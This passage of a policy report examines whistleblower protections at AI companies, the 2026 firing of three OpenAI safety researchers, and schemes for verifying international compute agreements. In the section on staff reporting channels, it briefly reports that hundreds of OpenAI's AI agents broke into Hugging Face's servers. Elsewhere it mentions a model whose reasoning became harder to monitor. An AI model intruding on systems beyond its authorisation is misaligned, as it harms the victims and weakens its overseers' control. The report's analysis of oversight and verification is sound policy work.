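An insider also has to judge whether the company has broken a law. Honest estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two, so an engineer who finds a figure 40 per cent too low may reasonably wonder whether it breaks the rules. Even a clear violation may not qualify for a reward. The SEC pays for tips about breaches of securities law, so a false compute figure in a prospectus could count if it mattered to investors, but the same figure in a declaration to the European Commission would not by itself. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers does not require member states to offer rewards. The False Claims Act could apply if a developer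 lied about compute to win or keep a government contract, but its scope here would be much narrower than in healthcare.

Finally, a whistleblower can receive a share of the money only after somebody collects it. In one case in 2025, the SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any penalties. Understating compute does not directly take money from anyone, so there may be nothing to recover except a fine. If Illinois paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of its maximum $1 million fine for a first violation, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000. That is similar to the $140,000 average under the False Claims Act, but the whistleblowers in that study came from neighbourhoods with incomes of roughly $75,000. An AI engineer who earned $500,000 and lost the same 8.6 per cent would lose $43,000 a year, and $140,000 would cover little more than three years of that loss.

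Under a treaty between states, there might be no fine. Szilard's proposal avoided this problem by making the accused government pay the award, but a government hiding a data centre would have little reason to pay.

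## Reporting channels for staff of AI companies

Staff at an AI company can see figures that satellite photographs and retests will not reveal. Engineers have the logs of training runs. Researchers try out models months before release and see test results that the company leaves out of its reports. Staff can also tell when the company skips a step it promised in its published safety framework.

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Outsiders could not have checked the promise, because OpenAI does not publish how it divides its chips between teams. Leike knew what his team had asked for and received, but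 he may not have known OpenAI's total, which is needed to work out the percentage.

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers investigated by reading the agents' written reasoning, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. METR later published its own account but needed OpenAI's permission to see the logs.

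### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about what they knew. Much of their pay was equity, a stake in the company that became theirs, or "vested", over several years. When they left, OpenAI gave them an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to mention that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity and exclude them from the occasional sales in which staff turned equity into cash.

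Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk.

The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Four days later Vox published leaked company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity. His signature proved that he had approved the powers but not that he had read the clause, since executives sign many long documents. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Former employees' silence before then was poor evidence that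 they had nothing to report.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

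In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any right to a whistleblower reward. An SEC rule bars anyone, including private companies, from stopping people from reporting possible breaches of securities law. OpenAI said that its policies protected such reports and that it had already changed its exit agreements. If the allegation was right, an employee who knew that OpenAI had given investors a false figure would have needed the company's permission to report it.

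### The law in December 2026

California was the first state to act on the letter's main complaint. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, forbids employers to punish staff for some warnings about dangers, even if the company has broken no law.

This protection applies only to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, according to the text published by FindLaw. SB 53 and the Illinois law define catastrophic risk the same way.

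LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would apparently exclude a danger of 49 deaths. It might also exclude hundreds of separate deaths, because the harm must come from a single incident. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the definition of a covered employee unprecedented and a high bar. LawAI thinks the definition is broad enough to include most people whose work relates to AI safety, but says a court may have to decide.

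New York's final AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no whistleblower protection. An earlier version protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns, but lawmakers removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Workers have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's in some ways. It covers contractors and, according to LawAI, reports of significant harm to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's portal, which accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

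The protections in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) have applied since October. The act defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the others, leaving out a model's escape from human control. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

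The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports.

In the table, "safety staff" stands for covered employees.

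| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and general labour law (in force) | Safety staff; other employees under the general law; no contractors | Safety staff: catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53. All employees: breaches of state or federal law | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues who can investigate; for breaches of law, any government agency | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees; state fine of up to $10,000 |
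| New York: general labour law (in force); RAISE Act (from January 2027) adds nothing | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Usually a supervisor first, then a public body such as the attorney general | Lawsuit for the job and lost pay |
| Illinois: AI Act (from January 2027) and general Whistleblower Act | Safety staff; other employees under the general law | Safety staff: catastrophic dangers and breaches of the AI Act. Others: breaches of law and dangers to the public | State emergency agency, attorney general, federal authorities, superiors | No penalty for retaliation in the AI Act; lawsuit under the general law |
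| Connecticut: Public Act 26-15 (since October 2026) and general law | All employees; extra protection for safety staff | All: breaches of law. Safety staff: catastrophic dangers | Public bodies for breaches; not specified for dangers | Fine of up to $1,000 per violation; lawsuit under the general law |
| EU: whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer at work | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Company channels, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in some cases | National courts; employer must justify a dismissal |
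| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failures to deal with dangers | Federal authorities, Congress, superiors | Labor Department complaint, then lawsuit; job back and double lost pay |

### An engineer's report of a false compute figure

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a new model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26 in the state laws. An engineer who maintains the computers, and has no safety duties, sees in the logs that 100,000 H100 chips ran for 41 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to

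100,000 × 41 × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

In California, she can report this with legal protection even if she is not on the safety team. If the true total is above the threshold, SB 53 required the developer to publish a transparency report before releasing the model. A developer that failed to do so violated SB 53, and the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency or a superior. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the law was broken, so she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

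A small change in the numbers could leave the engineer without legal protection. Suppose the developer had declared 1.1 × 10^26 and the true figure was 3 × 10^26. The developer would then have accepted that the law applied to it and published its reports. SB 53's ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risks and safety frameworks, so a false compute figure might not breach the Act. The engineer would have to identify another state or federal law that it broke. If the figure had gone to a federal agency, she could point to the law that makes it a crime to knowingly make a material false statement to one.

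A developer that understates its compute can also make it harder for its safety staff to use SB 53, which applies only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model above the threshold. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI. If a company claimed to be below the threshold, a covered employee who warned of a danger and lost her job might first have to prove in court how much compute the company had used. Connecticut's law also applies to a developer that intends to train such a model, but that intention may be no easier to prove.

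A contractor doing the engineer's job would have no protection in California. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions. LawAI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangers.

In New York, the engineer could send the logs through the attorney general's portal without giving her name. If the company identified her anyway, she would depend on the general labour law, which usually requires an employee to raise the problem with a supervisor before going to a public body. Her case may be clearer in Illinois from January 2027. A state law there requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with whatever information the state's emergency agency asks for, and penalises false information in it. If the agency asked for training compute, a false figure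 would breach the Act itself. The engineer would still need the general Whistleblower Act for protection, because she isn't a covered employee.

The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table that plainly requires developers to record training compute for regulators. The directive would protect an engineer in Paris who told the AI Office about a false figure, whether she was an employee or a contractor and whatever team she worked on. Her colleague in San Francisco could use the same encrypted channel, but if the company dismissed him, he would probably have to sue in California, where the general whistleblower law protects reports about breaches of state or federal law, not EU law. He would be in a stronger position if the company were publicly traded and the false figure had also misled its investors, because the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of securities fraud.

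The pending federal bill would fill only part of this gap. It would cover contractors and apply in every state, but according to Legal 500, it protects reports about breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and failures to deal with dangers. A report about a false figure sent only to EU or California authorities may not fall into any of these categories.

Even where the law protects an employee, it may not deter the company much. California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, about five seconds of Anthropic's recent revenue, and Connecticut's is $1,000, about half a second. A lawsuit is a bigger threat. In California, an employee must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to get damages, but Luskin objects that SB 53 itself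 does not mention back pay or compensation. Luskin also notes that SB 53 lets companies require private arbitration, which the federal bill would not.

### Company policies and whether staff trust them

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy tells staff they may report to government agencies without asking the company, and it provides a hotline for anonymous reports. In its 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised a way for staff to report anonymously if the company broke the framework. It also promised not to use agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was still the only leading developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety.

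SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except that it need not show them reports that accuse them. The Act guarantees access to the channel only for covered employees. LawAI thinks other employees would have legal protection if they used it to report a breach of the law, but companies might not give them access.

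Anonymity may also be weak in practice. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who wrote a report and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying. If only six people had seen both the logs and the declared compute figure, the company would know that one of them had probably written any report comparing the two.

Published policies do not show whether staff know about the channels or would dare to use them. More than 1,300 people signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking the American government to help pace AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes one of them, the OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang, who guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading developers. But joining hundreds of colleagues in calling for a policy is much less risky than accusing one's own employer of giving a regulator a false number. A survey would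 be better evidence if no answer could identify the person who gave it, as in the experiment with garment workers in Bangladesh.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read.

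The dispute began with a leak to the technology news site The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI opened an investigation. According to Hindustan Times, the company's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

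OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It had not approved the use of Signal, but a spokeswoman said this was not the only reason for the firings. The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it did not publish details.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed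 company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. Both sides agree that some of the three talked to Greenblatt on Signal, but outsiders have not seen the messages. thezvi acknowledges that OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence, but reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of the company's record. In 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The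 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

SB 53 might help the three employees OpenAI fired, because it protects warnings to superiors about catastrophic dangers. They worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees under the Act. If they could show that such warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. But the Act does not protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a government authority or part of the company.

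The case may discourage others whichever account is true, since staff can't tell from OpenAI's explanation what they have to avoid. Korbak, who is not a neutral witness, said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three had urged the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would address this fear. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they also asked it to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. In a memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

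Anthropic took a step towards such rules in October, when it gave METR's staff access to its systems similar to what its employees have. It also told employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the design of its models.

### Trade secrets and mistaken reports

Companies have good reasons to control what their staff disclose. A rival that learned the design of a new model could save years of research, and a foreign government might want the same information. An employee who shares a document with a trusted friend cannot control where it goes next. The Free Press Journal reports that, a few weeks before the dismissals, the authorities arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI.

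Employees can also be mistaken. The engineer's 41 days might include failed runs that do not count towards the model's total. If she had gone to a newspaper, the company would have faced a public accusation of fraud over an honest difference in counting. Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, also objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the state's general law already strongly protected AI companies' staff.

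Most of these risks are much smaller if the employee goes only to the authorities. An official can ask the company for its own calculation before anyone else hears of the complaint. A compute total also reveals far less than a model's design does. Since 2016, federal law has protected people from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Illinois also exempts covered employees' reports from its freedom of information law. However, the exemption cites the wrong section of the Act, and a company or journalist might try to exploit that error.

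The authorities also have to be able to act on what they learn. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything. For this reason, the *Right to Warn* letter called for staff to be able to go public as a last resort. SB 53 does not explicitly protect staff who do so, even when the danger is imminent. The EU directive protects them when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time.

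New York has started to build the necessary expertise. In November 2026 its attorney general set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and give technical help to other investigators, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit's staff could repeat the engineer's calculation in minutes if she sent them the logs. A warning that an unreleased model was dangerous would take much longer to check, because they would first need access to the model.

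## Proposals for checking AI agreements between states

An engineer in New York can report a false figure to the attorney general because the state government had no part in it. Under a treaty between rival powers, her own government might be hiding an AI project, and she would need to tell someone outside the country. Researchers have designed several ways to check compliance with such a treaty, but these are still plans, and nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

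### Four things to confirm

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for a scheme that covers the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to find. Suppose inspectors would detect a hidden data centre 30 per cent of the time and any other violation 90 per cent of the time. The state would build a hidden data centre, so inspectors would catch it only 30 per cent of the time, and raising the detection rate for other violations to 99 per cent would not help. Some rules need fewer checks. If a treaty only capped the number of chips each country could own, inspectors would have to look for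 hidden chips but could ignore how declared chips were used.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each meant to cover all four tasks by itself. Three monitor the chips and three rely on people.

### Watching the chips

The first layer uses security features inside the chips. A chip would keep a signed record of which code and data produced which model. Some AI chips already offer Confidential Computing, which can let one party run an agreed test on another's model without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. But outside researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and inspectors may not trust a chip that a rival country designed or made. Hardware flaws are also expensive to fix. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

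Another layer uses network taps, separate devices that record samples of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare these samples with the work the developer declared. Taps could go into existing data centres, but engineers would have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips before taps could capture all the traffic. Simpler taps would capture only part of it.

The third layer uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. From the readings, inspectors would estimate

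operations performed ≈ energy used × operations per unit of energy,

and ask the developer to account for the total. They would also repeat random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust. Electricity meters are common, but the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the type of work, and nobody has a complete method for estimating it.

Even a small error matters in a large data centre. If the centre has 100,000 H100s, a 5 per cent error amounts to 5,000 chips. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold for high-impact models.

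Taps and sensors cannot find an undeclared data centre. To find one, inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and recheck the location and owner of a random sample. Chips already sold, especially smuggled ones, would be harder to track.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year. Covering more of the world's chips would take one to three years of intense work. New features inside chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to design them and then sell enough of the new chips to make a difference. States that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely on other methods at first.

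### A whistleblower programme between rivals

Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know about some violations, such as the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose that each state regularly send relevant staff to an inspector-controlled building near the developer's offices. Staff would go in person because a government might be monitoring their phones and computers. Every meeting would last the same length of time, so that a long one would not reveal who had reported something. Investigating some companies without a complaint works on the same principle. Harack and colleagues consider a version in which a large group of staff could travel to a neutral facility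 and answer questions on a computer over many days. The inspectors would receive only the anonymous results at the end.

Sending every employee would often be impractical, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000. The state would therefore propose a list of the most relevant people, and inspectors would compare it with scientific publications, social media and the usual number of staff for such work. Inspectors could also test whether the people who came knew what their jobs required, and anyone on the list could tell them that a colleague had been left off.

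Baker and colleagues suggest putting the relevant part of the declaration on a computer in the meeting building, because staff may never have seen it. Representatives of both sides would supervise the room without being able to see the screen. An engineer could then notice, for example, that a run she remembers as lasting 41 days is listed as 20. The inspectors would take away only a hash, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that she had seen the same declaration they had received.

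Different violations would be visible to different people, as this table adapted from Baker and colleagues shows.

| Violation | Who would probably know |
|---|---|
| False or rule-breaking declaration | Researchers and engineers who did the work; officials who ordered or coordinated the violation |
| Undeclared work in a known data centre | Researchers, engineers and officials involved; staff who run the data centre |
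| Undeclared data centre | Researchers, engineers and officials involved; builders, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips and power; finance and legal staff |

Insiders may therefore be most useful for finding hidden data centres, where taps and sensors are no help.

The programme could reward whistleblowers, but only when other evidence confirms their reports. It could also offer asylum. Harack and colleagues mention permanent sanctuary for the whistleblower and their family in a third country aligned with neither side. To protect commercial and military secrets, the two sides would agree in advance what inspectors could ask and what staff could disclose. An engineer could describe a violation and give enough information to investigate it, but could not hand over model weights, training data or code. A published list of permitted subjects would also give honest staff clear rules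 of the kind that the researchers fired by OpenAI had asked for.

The strength of all this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose 300 people know, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any round of visits. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

If the government limits the secret to 20 trusted people, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does falls to 2 per cent. Twenty rounds of visits would raise it only to 33 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they might fall after the first arrest.

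The number of people needed may also shrink as AI does more of the work. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still manage projects and build data centres, and suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a few years of research could probably make current AI systems refuse to break international agreements, but this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems. A government could also leave out the requirement when training its own systems, although the people who did so would be potential whistleblowers.

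### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews could reveal a violation even if nobody wanted to report it. Inspectors would ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for conflicting answers. The IAEA can already interview declared nuclear staff. The method fails if the people who know the secret can lie convincingly, or if inspectors never interview them. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

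The sixth layer is national intelligence, which includes human sources, intercepted messages and hacking. It already exists and does not need the other side's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weak agencies could count on the United States and China to watch each other.

Harack and colleagues doubt that even the best intelligence agencies could reliably follow the details of a rival's computing. An agency that finds a violation may also not disclose it, to protect its source. If it does disclose it, other governments have to decide whether to believe an accusation they cannot check, as they did with Curveball's claims about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq.

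Even an imperfect technical check can make a whistleblower programme more effective. A state that wanted to defeat the checks on its chips would need specialists to help, and each specialist is another person who might talk.

### Could insiders carry an agreement?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and puts whistleblowing among those a country can use without the other side's consent. A country can offer rewards or asylum from abroad without that consent. But a determined government might stop its staff from contacting anyone, and the remedy Wasil and colleagues suggest, regular in-person meetings, would usually need that government's consent.

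Their precedent is the SEC's reward programme. They write that in 2016 three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. This is encouraging evidence about companies, but treaty inspectors would not have the authority over a great power that an American regulator has over a bank.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" for a wide range of rules. Baker and colleagues think both could give some assurance with little preparation, but consider their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues do not think an agreement should depend on them. A government can choose who learns a secret and put pressure on those who do, and inspectors cannot rule out either. Harack and colleagues expect the programmes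 to be useful where little is at stake, but not where a government believes its security depends on cheating.

These four opinions are not independent. Wasil and colleagues credit Mauricio Baker with the idea of regular meetings, and the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues shares an author with each of the other two. Their disagreement about how far to trust insiders is therefore more informative than their agreement, because they differ despite knowing each other's work well.

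The historical cases support the cautious view, at least about what can be inferred when no insider comes forward. Vanunu and Kamel showed that insiders can expose a secret state programme, but Israel and Iraq had run theirs for years before that. A credible report could justify an immediate inspection, but several rounds of visits in which no one reported a violation would be only weak evidence that a state was complying.

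Physical inspections may be a better foundation until the hardware is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that access can often make up for missing technology. If governments let them in, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They could also require that chips be split into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group but only a slow link to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could enforce this without seeing any code.

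A closed state might accept such inspections sooner than private meetings with its scientists. Until 1987 the superpowers checked their nuclear weapons agreements only by their own means, such as satellites. Then the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile sites. Harack and colleagues think a visitor to a data centre would learn few secrets by looking at the building and the equipment. A scientist knows far more. Governments have also shown little interest in earlier proposals for citizens to report treaty violations. Baker and colleagues would let the treaty count it as a violation if a state agreed to the meetings and later stopped them, but this gives a reluctant state another reason not to sign.

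Governments would also worry about spying, because the meetings would give a rival's officials regular time alone with the people who know the most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest hiring interviewers from third countries. They add that staff could tell their own government if an inspector pressed them for forbidden information. Harack and colleagues consider a stricter rule under which each person would give only a single yes or no, and the inspectors would see only the combined result.

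Such a rule would protect secrets well but make the answers hard to use. Suppose 300 employees take part and 1 per cent of them falsely say yes, by mistake or out of spite. The inspectors would receive about three false accusations in every round, and they could not tell these from true ones or know where to look. Allowing staff to say more would make investigations easier but increase the risk of espionage, a trade-off that neither proposal removes.

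### Nuclear tools for AI

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with reluctant states for decades, so some of their methods may be worth copying. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The agency compares what a state reports with what its inspectors find and with other information, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments.

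Krawec rates a public database as highly feasible for AI. The IAEA's version collects news, research and social media posts twice a day, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting and sorting the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI's database of data centres is already a partial version.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA trade data they have no duty to report, and AI developers could similarly publish more about their computing use and safety tests. A complete inventory of every data centre's hardware, modelled on the IAEA's itemised lists of nuclear material, gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one.

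The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how well it would detect cheating. A database of public information is easy to build, but the people running a secret project try to keep it out. The inventory would be much more useful because inspectors could compare it with the chips in the building.

Many nuclear verification tools measure the material itself, and AI has no good equivalent. Inspectors could tell from residues when North Korea had separated plutonium. Chips do not normally keep a record of their past calculations, so a treaty would have to require one.

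### A system built from existing parts

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a more recent design that tries to create such a record with equipment that is already available. Technicians could add the system to existing data centres. The aim is to install it in weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent.

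Network taps would calculate a hash of each piece of work and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the developer kept the data. The inspectors would later choose some hashes at random, and the developer would have to put the matching data into a secure set of computers with no outside connection. If the developer had changed the data, the hash would no longer match. The computers would repeat the work and give only the answer to a question agreed in advance, such as whether the model was on an approved list. Several devices from different suppliers would repeat the calculations, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

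Random checks can be powerful when a violation involves many pieces of work. If inspectors check one piece in 10,000 and a state runs 50,000 forbidden ones, the chance that they select at least one is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent.

This works only for data centres that have taps.

False alarms could be a problem too. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of pieces of work a day. If hardware errors made one honest piece in a million fail, 3 million daily checks would produce three false alarms a day. Ignoring them would give cheats an excuse, but treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the treaty. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, with temporary pauses or partial penalties if doubts remain.

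The design is a working draft, published to invite corrections, and Cankaya considers its analysis of possible attacks underdeveloped. Its schedule is more ambitious than the one to three years that Harack and colleagues expect for broad coverage. The design also relies on guards and regular inspections, so states would need to negotiate access before anyone could install it.

### Is compute still worth counting?

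All these schemes focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Data and algorithms take up little physical space, and electricity has many other uses. AI chips are specialised, and a large project needs thousands of them.

But dangerous models will probably need less compute as developers find more efficient methods. If the requirement halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore warns that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, which would mean more visits and more objections.

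Cankaya objects to relying on total training compute for a different reason. Inspectors can't learn much from the total about whether a developer used only approved models or avoided banned uses. This supports recording each piece of work done on the chips. A fixed limit on compute will probably become less useful each year, but inspectors can still learn a great deal from what the chips are doing.

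Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement is likely to keep a particular AI capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way for governments to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.
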